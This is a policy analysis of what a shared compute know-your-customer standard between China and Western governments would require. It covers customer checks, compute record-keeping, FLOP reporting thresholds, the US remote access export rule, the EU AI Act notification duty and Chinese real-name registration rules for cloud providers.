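# What a common compute customer standard would require of China

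## What a common customer standard would ask of governments and cloud companies

A compute customer standard is a set of rules for companies that rent out the processing power used to build artificial intelligence. The rules require a company to establish who its customers are, keep records of what they rent, and tell the government when someone trains a very large AI model. Banks have had similar duties for decades, known as know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Under a common standard, China and Western states would all impose the same rules on their own cloud companies, and their governments would exchange some of the results. No such standard exists, though the United States and the European Union have proposed or adopted parts of one for themselves, and researchers have drafted others.

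### Why rented computing power

Developers produce an AI model in a training run, a continuous computation that can last months. The usual measure of its size is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that the chips carry out. The largest runs need thousands to tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips specialised for this arithmetic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that these chips generally have to be close together. That makes computing power easier to supervise than data or algorithms. An outsider can detect a large cluster, its owner can cut off a user, and billing records show how much computing power each user consumed.

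Few companies own such clusters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch bases these figures on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and its count for China excludes smuggled chips.

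China's cloud market is concentrated too, though the evidence is less direct. Alibaba Cloud had 37% of mainland spending on cloud infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, Huawei Cloud 17% and Tencent Cloud about 10%, according to Omdia's market research release *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025*. Those shares cover all cloud services, including storage and databases, so they are only a rough guide to who has the accelerators.

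Many developers supply their own compute, which complicates a customer standard. Google trains its models on machines it owns, and Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, also makes the Qwen models. Heim and colleagues want such firms to count as compute providers to themselves, since a company could otherwise escape the rules by calling its use internal. They acknowledge that a firm reporting on itself has a motive to misreport, and suggest inspections and whistleblower schemes for that case.

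### Where the idea came from

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) worked out in detail an idea Microsoft had already floated, customer checks for AI computing. The proposal was addressed to the US government, and China was one of the reasons for it. The US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who their customers were. Egan and Heim thought a blanket ban on such rentals would make American cloud companies lose customers and push China towards its own hardware. Monitoring promised finer control, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller cannot call back an exported chip.

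Proposals for a common customer standard draw on banking rules, including their failures. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Once banks began reporting cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs into smaller sums to avoid being reported, a practice known as structuring. A developer could similarly avoid reporting by splitting a training run across several clouds.

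The 2024 paper, which Heim and Egan wrote with six others, gave providers a wider role. Besides checking customers, providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues treated reporting separately. They argued that in many cases a provider should hold its records and release them only on a legal demand, but that very large training runs might justify a report without one. Their example was Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order, since revoked, that set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. They also argued that no such scheme would last without an international agreement, and acknowledged that they had not worked out the scheme's legal side.

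### The four tasks

A common standard built on these proposals would contain four tasks. The first three fall on the provider and the last on governments.

**Identify the customer.** Egan and Heim's list includes the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. For key staff and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company), it includes name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity number. They borrowed a US definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check the answers against government registers and ask whether the customer plans to sublet the chips. Most of this is easy to collect because a company that can afford a large cluster has already given the same papers to its bank, but shell companies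 are the weak point, as they are in banking.

One part of the 2023 list would have to be dropped from any standard that China signs. Egan and Heim wanted providers to flag customers with a "high-risk" profile. The signs they suggested include strong links to a "country of concern", directors with current posts at its research institutions, and large flows of data to or from it. They had China in mind. Beijing would be very unlikely to order Alibaba Cloud to apply that test, and if each side wrote its own version, each would presumably name the other. The two sides could still share the simpler requirements to record who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing power it rented.

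A common standard would ask cloud providers to **keep records** of what each customer rents. Providers already log the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours, because they bill by the hour. From those logs, a provider can calculate each customer's total FLOP without reading the customer's code or data (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Egan and Heim would also have providers record refusals, so that an investigator could later see who had tried to rent a large cluster and failed. The purpose of a rental is much harder to record reliably. Training a model and serving a finished one to users both take a great deal of computing, and some clouds sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's workload. The layout of the cluster and the network between the chips, which the provider knows from the order,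 give some indication of the purpose.

**Reporting large runs.** According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. A duty to report everything would therefore make the few cases that matter hard to find, so reporting needs a threshold. Egan and Heim wanted it set at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, with internal warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of it. They expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. They also wanted regular reviews, because better algorithms get the same capability from less computing. The identity check has to come first because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, nobody can enforce a reporting threshold without knowing who is using the chips.

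The obvious way to evade a threshold is structuring, which means splitting a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would be worthwhile. They argued that each new generation of models needs about ten times the computing of the last, so a developer would have to use more than ten providers to keep every share below a threshold set just above current models, and few providers have enough chips. That reasoning holds for a run ten times over the threshold, but a run of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP needs only two providers to stay under 10^26 at each, though training would be slower. Providers have to share information to catch this, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls for an information-sharing platform among them. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in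 common without revealing the rest of their lists.

**Governments would share some of this information with each other.** A developer can split a run across borders as well as across companies, or move it to whichever country checks least. The banking precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989. It issues 40 recommendations for members to write into law and publishes a list of countries that fall short. A separate network, the Egmont Group, lets 166 national financial intelligence units share what they find. Both the 2023 and the 2024 papers propose a body like the Task Force for computing power. Between allies, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider report to the customer's home government, which would then pass on an agreed part of the report.

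This is by far the hardest of the four tasks between the United States and China, and Heim and colleagues give reasons on both sides. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and companies to help the intelligence services on request. In 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to obtain access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Either government could treat the other's reports as a source of intelligence. The main incentive that Heim and colleagues propose for reluctant states is access to advanced chips in return for joining. Washington already withholds those chips from China on other grounds, so the incentive would work only if Washington were willing to relax its controls.

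### What exists on paper

Later proposals have mostly avoided this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which a joint technical body would pass information about declared training runs to both Washington and Beijing. It would also cap the size of runs, which goes much further than a customer standard, and no government has adopted it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list customer checks among the tools for a worldwide pause in AI training and say that they do not assume the political will for one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the technical feasibility of ways to verify an international agreement, but leaves aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that make up most of the difficulty for a standard that includes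 China.

### The Chinese bodies that would run it

At least five Chinese bodies would have a hand in these tasks.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data, and Article 31 of the Data Security Law, in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), puts it in charge of drafting most of the export rules for "important data", a legal class that could turn out to include training-run reports.
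- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecommunications and cloud businesses, which gives it a direct hold on the providers.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and the national identity records against which a provider would check a person's name.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, steers where the large computing centres go.
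- The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, would probably want a say in anything that a foreign government is to read.

China could choose which agency would receive a provider's report, but a foreign government would need to know which one to contact. Article 15 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in LexisNexis' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, lets people report threats to the cyberspace, telecommunications or public security authorities, and each must act promptly on the reports it receives. That rule covers complaints, not routine filings by cloud companies, but it suggests that Beijing is used to several agencies sharing this kind of task.

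### A specimen case

In a hypothetical case, a developer in Hangzhou rents 20,000 accelerators for 180 days from a licensed Chinese cloud company, which houses them at a site in Inner Mongolia. The standard in this example requires an eight-field report on any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

| Field | Entry in the invented case | Where the provider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The Hangzhou developer, with its registration number | Customer's papers, checked against the company register |
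| Owner | The natural person or persons who control the developer | Customer's declaration, checked where registers allow |
| Provider | The licensed Chinese cloud company | Its own licence |
| Site | The data centre in Inner Mongolia | Its own records |
| Chip type and number | Model of accelerator; 20,000 units | Contract and allocation logs |
| Start and end dates | First and last day of the 180 | Contract and billing records |
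| Total FLOP | An estimate at signing, a final figure at the end | Calculation from the usage logs |
| Stated purpose | For example, training a general-purpose language model | Customer's declaration |

The provider would hold much more than this in its own files, including the home addresses and identity numbers of the people behind the developer, but it would not have to share those in this example. It would also know about the run early. Orders of this size take weeks to negotiate with a sales team, and Egan and Heim expected the customer check to happen during that time, before the run starts.

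Two of the entries, the owner and the purpose, depend heavily on the customer's word. An investigator may be able to disprove a false claim about ownership using company registers and bank records. A false purpose is harder to expose, because the provider can see that the chips are in use but not what they are being used for.

The FLOP figure has a different weakness. It comes from the provider's own logs, but those cover all the computing the developer did in the 180 days, including trial runs and false starts. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total is two to four times the computing in the training run itself. The Hangzhou developer could therefore use well over 10^26 FLOP in Inner Mongolia without any single run exceeding that threshold. The standard would have to say whether the threshold applies to the total or to a single run, and China and the Western states would have to use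 the same measure for their reports to be comparable.

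## Start from the duties that already exist in the United States and Europe

The United States has a binding rule that requires chip suppliers to find out who rents their chips abroad, and the European Union has one that requires developers to report very large models. Neither is a general customer standard for cloud companies. The closest is an American proposal from January 2024, which appears to have stalled.

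### The American proposal of 2024

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their customers. The proposal relied on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed in January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers. These hackers often went through foreign resellers, which generally do not track who their customers are, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024). Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, added the training of large AI models.

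Each cloud company would have had to run a customer identification programme like those that US banks have run since 2003. Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) lists the minimum information required: the customer's name and address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses used to access the account. The proposal also covered beneficial owners, under the definition that Egan and Heim used. The inclusion of payment details and IP addresses shows that BIS still had hackers in mind, because these details help an investigator trace an account but give little idea of how much computing a customer is using.

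The American company would also have had to certify its foreign resellers' programmes every year, investigate failures and, where necessary, end their contracts. BIS could have inspected the written programmes and demanded changes, or exempted companies that followed good security practice.

The proposal's other main duty was to report to the Commerce Department any foreign customer's transaction that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of accelerator, which are also among the eight fields in the Hangzhou example. The words "could result" would have been hard to apply because a cloud company would have had to guess what the customer might do with the chips.

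BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports. The customer checks rest on the separate 2021 order, so the Commerce Department could in principle issue a final rule on them without the training reports.

A common standard could not simply copy this proposal, because it applied only to foreign customers. If China adopted the same rule, Chinese clouds would check American and European developers but not the Hangzhou developer, the kind of customer Western governments would want to know about. Both sides would have to require checks on their own companies too.

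### Where 10^26 comes from

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations that would apply until the Commerce Department defined which models developers should report. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the general threshold was roughly five times as high.

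The order also required anyone who acquired a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters in one data centre with fast links between the machines and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard accelerator of 2023. The US government had already tried to combine reports on training runs with reports on large clusters, though the duties fell on developers and cluster owners rather than on cloud providers as such.

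The threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after the order ended. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, uses it to define a frontier model, and the law's duties also fall on developers.

### How the remote access rule works

Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could still rent them in third countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips (National Law Review, 2026). BIS responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It published the rule on 19 November 2026, with immediate effect. According to the BIS (2026) press release, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

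The new section 744.24 of the US export regulations requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that advanced chips or servers are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group.

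Splitting the chips among several buildings does not avoid the threshold, because it also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system, even if the link is only digital. Splitting them among customers does not seem to avoid it either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as the access that all covered companies receive at the site or linked sites. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would together cross the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead describes access by a single company, so operators with many small Chinese customers have reason to ask BIS which count applies.

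The customer check works through the sale of hardware:

1. The supplier asks the foreign data centre for information about its own know-your-customer checks. These should show whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers.
2. The supplier keeps that information so that it can produce it for BIS.
3. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the regulations presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything.
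4. If it ships without a licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that renting more than the threshold to covered companies later would require one.

The last step matters because the duty continues after delivery. If a data centre switches from German to Chinese customers, the change counts as an in-country transfer under the regulations, even though the chips don't move, and the operator itself then needs a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule also covers a customer from outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data centre in Japan would therefore have to ask a Japanese AI laboratory about its clients as well as its shareholders.

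Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to covered companies have a 90-day grace period, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026) expects it to include anything above 12,000,000 TPP. The deeper problem, according to WilmerHale, is that BIS does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would release the data centre from.

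### A licensing rule aimed at China

The remote access rule contains much of what a customer standard would need, including ownership checks and record-keeping, but it has a different purpose. Under a neutral reporting duty, cloud providers would report every large customer and continue serving them. The remote access rule applies when a customer is connected to China or another listed country, and the US government then decides whether the supplier may proceed. BIS promises to consider applications case by case, so the rule stops short of a ban, but a Chinese customer still needs US approval, which a German customer usually does not. Beijing has threatened countermeasures.

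BIS does not receive a regular list of customers either. The data centre and the supplier keep most of the information until BIS asks for it or someone applies for a licence. There are two exceptions.

One exception covers commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for users of a shop or social network. A covered company needs no licence if it uses the computing only for such a system and the system cannot generate new text, images or other content. BIS must then receive a report naming the company, its aggregate TPP and the checks carried out, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). This report is the closest the rule comes to ordinary reporting of a rental, though it applies to a use that regulators consider relatively harmless.

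The other exception concerns chip shipments. The rule introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes recipients that have a US headquarters or a US parent. Suppliers that use this exclusion must report to BIS every month. The reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They could help BIS estimate how many chips are at a site, but they do not show who rents the chips.

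Washington also requires customer checks in China as a condition of some export licences. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a Chinese recipient of certain advanced chips must use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. A company that buys under such a licence therefore has to screen its customers against American restrictions. The rule shows that Washington considers the checks technically possible in a Chinese data centre, but it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept them in a common standard, since the buyer agrees to them in return for chips.

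The new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, though renting them in Malaysia would trigger it. The 2024 proposal would have covered the Virginia rental, since it applied to American cloud companies with foreign customers.

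### Who counts as a Chinese customer

Law firms describe the covered companies differently, though most repeat the headquarters and ultimate-parent test. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes any entity located in a listed country, or owned or controlled by people or companies there. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) simply refers to companies located in 22 countries.

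The likely reason is that the rule contains two tests. The licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, while the note on customer checks refers more broadly to direct or indirect ownership or control. If a Shanghai fund owns 30% of an AI company based in Singapore, the data centre should find and record that stake, but the stake alone might not make the fund the company's ultimate parent. Holland & Knight nevertheless think the note may expand the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control without majority ownership. A cautious supplier would apply the wider test, because a mistake could break export law.

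A common standard would need the same two steps of finding the owners and then deciding which of them matter. The second step could be much simpler if every customer above a certain size had to be reported, because the provider would only need to record the owner's nationality and would not have to decide whether the customer counts as Chinese.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. Since November 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country. BIS now says that "for" always included exports on such a company's behalf. One of its examples is a data centre where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement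 to report themselves.

This older test covers different data centres from the new one. If a Chinese company rents 300 of the 400 H100s at a small site, it uses 75% of the capacity but rents only about 4.7 million TPP, well below the new threshold. If it rents 2,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a large site, it rents nearly 32 million TPP but uses only 2% of the capacity.

There are good reasons to doubt BIS's claims about earlier deployments. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims "significant but contestable". In BIS's favor, the text's phrase "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity",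 and the 2009 advice concerned the cloud service rather than the earlier shipment of the chips. But few companies could have guessed the 50% figure before BIS announced it.

BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

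The dispute affects how willing companies are to keep and share good records, because a data centre that carefully documents its Chinese customers may be producing evidence of its own past violations. A common standard would probably need to give some protection to companies that report honestly.

### The European notification

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts the duty on developers. Under Articles 51 and 52, a developer must notify the European Commission when it has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The developer must do so within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model trained with this much compute poses a "systemic risk", which brings further duties on testing and security, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The notification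 duty has applied since August 2025.

The European rule applies to any developer that puts a model above the threshold on the EU market, wherever the developer is based or trained the model, so Alibaba has the same duty as OpenAI. That makes it a better precedent for a common standard than either American rule. But it doesn't cover models that a developer never offers in Europe, such as those a company keeps for its own use or builds only for the Chinese market.

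Cloud providers have no equivalent duty to notify the Commission, so if a developer doesn't report a model, the Commission gets no routine report from the cloud provider either. The Commission can classify a model on its own initiative, including after a warning from its scientific panel, but only if someone notices the model first.

The EU AI Act counts the cumulative computation used to train a model, which may span several stages and more than one cloud provider. A single provider would struggle to produce that figure, because its billing records do not show which computation trained which model. A common standard that used the European measure would therefore need information from the developer as well as the cloud provider.

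### Capacity and training runs

The American and European thresholds cover very different customers because the American one measures how much computing power is available to a customer at one time, while the European one measures how much computing went into a model.

One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 12,000,000 TPP is about 758 of them. Dividing TPP by the bit length gives peak speed. At 16 bits, a common format for training, 12,000,000 TPP gives a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Training runs can't sustain that peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% of the peak, a reasonable assumption for a large run, the cluster would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second and take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or roughly ten and a half years, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Training at 8 bits could halve that time.

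The same calculation for larger clusters gives:

| Number of H100s | Aggregate TPP | Time to 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 (remote access rule) | 12 million | about 13 months | about 10.5 years |
| 20,000 (as in the Hangzhou example) | 317 million | about 15 days | about 146 days |
| 101,000 (cluster threshold in the 2023 order) | 1.6 billion | about 3 days | about 29 days |

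A Chinese company that uses 1,000 H100s abroad to run a chatbot would trigger the American licence requirement even if it trained no models. A French developer with no covered owners or clients could use 100,000 H100s in Norway to train a model above 10^26 FLOP without triggering section 744.24, but it would have to notify the Commission if it offered the model in the EU.

The Hangzhou developer is close to the reporting threshold. If its 20,000 accelerators were as fast as H100s, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, enough to require a report if the standard counts all the compute the customer used. By Egan and Heim's ratio, total compute is two to four times that of the final run, so the final run alone would use 0.3 to 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With slower chips, even the total could fall below it.

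A capacity threshold would still be useful in a common standard, because a cloud provider knows the number of chips before the rental begins. Crossing the threshold could trigger the identity check, and the report could follow if the customer's use approached 10^26 FLOP. But 758 H100s would be a very low threshold for reports to a foreign government.

The existing rules and the stalled proposal divide the work as follows:

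| Rule | Who has the duty | Trigger | Data collected | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 US proposal, customer checks (apparently never final) | US clouds and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer opens an account | Name, address, payment, contact details, internet addresses, beneficial owners | The cloud; yearly certifications go to the Commerce Department |
| 2024 US proposal, training reports (apparently never final) | US clouds and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer's transaction could lead to a large AI model with cyber risks | Customer's details, estimated operations, dates, type of chip | Commerce Department |
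| Remote access rule, licence requirement (in force) | Chip suppliers and, after delivery, foreign data centres | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from China or other listed countries | The data centre's customer checks, including ownership and control | The supplier; BIS on request or in a licence application |
| Remote access rule, recommender exclusion (in force) | Whoever relies on the exclusion | A covered company uses the computing only for a recommender system | Company name, aggregate TPP, checks carried out | BIS |
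| Remote access rule, monthly reports (in force) | Chip suppliers | Unlicensed shipments to US-owned recipients in five named countries | Parties and parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity, date | BIS |
| EU AI Act notification (in force) | Developers that offer models in the EU | More than 10^25 FLOP used to train a general-purpose model | Information showing that the model meets the threshold | European Commission |

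## Check who the customer is under China's real-name rules

Chinese law already forbids cloud companies from serving customers who have not given their true identity. Real-name registration covers domestic as well as foreign customers, so it applies to the Hangzhou developer, whereas the American proposal of 2024 covered only foreign customers. China is therefore ahead of the United States on the first task of a common standard. But Chinese cloud companies do not have to find out who owns the customer or what the chips are for, and they may not know who the real user is when someone borrows an account or resells computing power.

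### The law behind the check

The general duty is in the Cybersecurity Law. An amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), and the duty moved from Article 24 to Article 26. In the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Article 26 applies to companies that provide internet access, domain names, telephone lines, publishing or messaging. The article does not mention cloud computing, so a company that only rents out chips could argue that it provides none of these services.

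The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since 1 December 2022, leaves much less room for that argument. Article 21 (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反电信网络诈骗法*, 2022) covers server hosting, server space rental and cloud services. The provider must ask for true identity information when it signs the agreement or confirms the service, and must refuse a customer who withholds it. The law is aimed at fraud, but the identity check applies to every customer. The law does not define which documents prove an identity, so cloud companies have to settle the details.

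Under the Cybersecurity Law, a company that skips the check faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000 if it refuses to correct the fault or the breach is serious. The fraud law raises the maximum for serious cases to RMB 5 million, about $735,000 at the exchange rate of April 2026, and managers can be fined personally up to RMB 200,000. These fines are small compared with the price of a large rental. The Hangzhou developer's 20,000 accelerators would run for 86 million chip-hours in 180 days, so even at $1 per chip-hour, the maximum fine would be less than 1% of the rental price. Both laws also allow the authorities to suspend the provider's business or revoke its licence, which is a far stronger deterrent.

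The rules on keeping records are weaker. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, and the fraud law sets no period for a cloud customer's identity papers. Six months is about as long as the Hangzhou rental, so a provider that kept logs only for the legal minimum could start deleting the earliest ones just as the developer finished. The logs also may not show how many chips the customer used, because they record the state of the network and security incidents. A common standard would need a longer period, counted from the end of the rental.

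### The state's own identity service

Since July 2025, people in China have also been able to prove who they are through a national online identity service. The police check a person's documents, then issue a "network number", a string of letters and digits that does not reveal the person's name, and a digital certificate containing that number. Under the Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), the service is voluntary and open only to individuals, not companies. A cloud provider could use it to check the identity of the person who signs for a customer.

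By July 2026, 40 million people had enrolled, and the service had carried out 280 million checks for more than 530 apps and websites. These figures come from the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau, in Guan (2026), *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年*. Enrolled users are still a small share of China's more than one billion internet users.

The service fits poorly with a customer standard because it is designed to keep names from companies. If a platform has to verify a user but has no legal need to keep the identity papers, the service sends it only the result of the check. The provider would then know that the police had verified its customer's director, without necessarily learning the director's identity number. Beijing might like that arrangement because a provider could report that a real person stands behind the customer without any personal data leaving the police system. A foreign government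 would learn very little from such a report. If the standard requires providers to hold the underlying details, China would have to write that into a law or an administrative regulation, because the 2025 measures allow the service to release identity papers to a platform only on that basis and with the person's consent.

The Cyberspace Administration and ten other bodies have issued rules for a further system, the "distributed digital identity", which is due on 1 March 2027. It records a permanent identifier on a blockchain run by an operator that the Cyberspace Administration authorises. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) warns that the authorities could use it to connect a person's finances, movements and online activity. The group campaigns against Chinese surveillance, but the rules do encourage links to tax, transport and digital currency, which support its concern. A common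 standard can avoid the problem because nearly all customers large enough to matter are companies, which a provider can check through the company register.

### Opening an account

Alibaba Cloud's procedure depends on the kind of customer.

- **A Chinese individual** needs a personal account with Alipay, the payment service, that has already passed an identity check. Until the customer completes this step, Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification* does not allow any purchase. The cloud account then belongs to that person.
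- **A Chinese company** can submit a photograph of its business licence, the identity number of its legal representative (the person who acts for it in law) and a company Alipay account whose details match, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Verify your identity using an enterprise Alipay account*. It can also verify itself through a bank deposit. Software reviews some applications automatically, and Alibaba Cloud quotes three business days for a manual review.
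- **A foreign company** that wants computing in mainland China gives its country of registration, name, registration number and registered address, with images of its registration certificate. A foreign individual gives a passport or driving licence. Alibaba Cloud usually takes one or two days to review these. A customer who fails can submit new information, and one who cannot complete the check at all can choose the company's Hong Kong data centres, to which the mainland requirement does not apply.

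Huawei Cloud also accepts a certificate from the foreign company's home country. According to its *What Do I Need to Know When Purchasing Cloud Services*, it asks for documents from a Chinese entity, such as a branch office, only if the customer wants to offer internet services. A foreign developer that trained a model in China and served it elsewhere would therefore probably not need a Chinese branch to rent from Huawei.

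Tencent Cloud sells an identity service that compares people's details with official mainland databases. In *Information Compliance in China*, the company quotes three to seven business days for the identity check on a new domain name. A website then needs a government filing, which the local communications authority takes about 20 more business days to process. That filing is the most thorough of these checks, but it applies to websites, and a developer can train a model for months without a website.

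Smaller providers work in much the same way. *How to Complete Enterprise Real-Name Authentication* lists three ways for companies to verify their identity with Unicloud, one of which relies on a payment into the cloud account. Unicloud generally reviews the business licence within two business days, and applications lapse if the customer does not complete them within ten days.

The American clouds in China are stricter about foreign customers. Microsoft requires a state-registered business licence from companies that use Azure in China, which the Chinese company 21Vianet operates. Amazon Web Services appears to open its Chinese accounts only to mainland legal entities. A German developer would have to rent through a Chinese subsidiary. The cloud's records would show a Chinese customer, and only someone who looked into the subsidiary's ownership would find the German parent.

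These checks all adequately establish that a company or person exists and that the applicant has access to its papers or payment account. But a one-day review of a photographed certificate is weak evidence for a foreign company, because Chinese databases do not cover such companies. Under a common standard, providers could ask the register in the customer's home country to confirm the certificate.

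### Compared with the American list

The table sets the customer information in the 2024 American proposal against Chinese law and against Alibaba Cloud's procedure for a Chinese company.

| American proposal | Required of Chinese clouds by law? | What Alibaba Cloud obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Name on the business licence |
| Address | Not expressly | Registered address on the licence |
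| Means and source of payment | Not expressly | An Alipay or bank account in the customer's name |
| Email addresses and telephone numbers | Not expressly | At least one of them, because it sends the result of the check by email or text message |
| IP addresses used for access | Not in the identity check, though network logs may contain them | Not among the registration papers |
| Beneficial owners | No | Not among the registration papers |

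Alibaba Cloud checks payment more closely than the fraud law requires. Before a company pays by bank transfer, it must confirm that the name on its bank account matches its verified identity, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Corporate bank transfer*. This gives an investigator a second way to trace the company, since the bank has done its own checks. Alibaba also collects the legal representative's identity number, which is not on the American list.

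Another advantage for China is that each company has its own identifying number, called the unified social credit code. Under Alibaba Cloud's *Change a business entity or update a company name*, a customer must change its verification if the code shows that the account has passed to a different company. Two providers could compare codes to find out whether they serve the same customer, even if that customer has changed its name.

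### Who owns the customer

A business licence does not show who owns a company. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *公司登记管理实施办法* (2024) requires it to show nine items, including the name, address, legal representative, registered capital, business scope and credit code, but not the shareholders. Their names are in the company register. In Shanghai, the shareholders of a domestic limited company, its directors and its legal representative must all pass an identity check with a face scan before the company can register, according to the Shanghai government's *企业设立登记实名认证指南*. The scan makes it hard to register a company in a stranger's name, but it does not prevent the use of a nominee who willingly holds shares for someone else.

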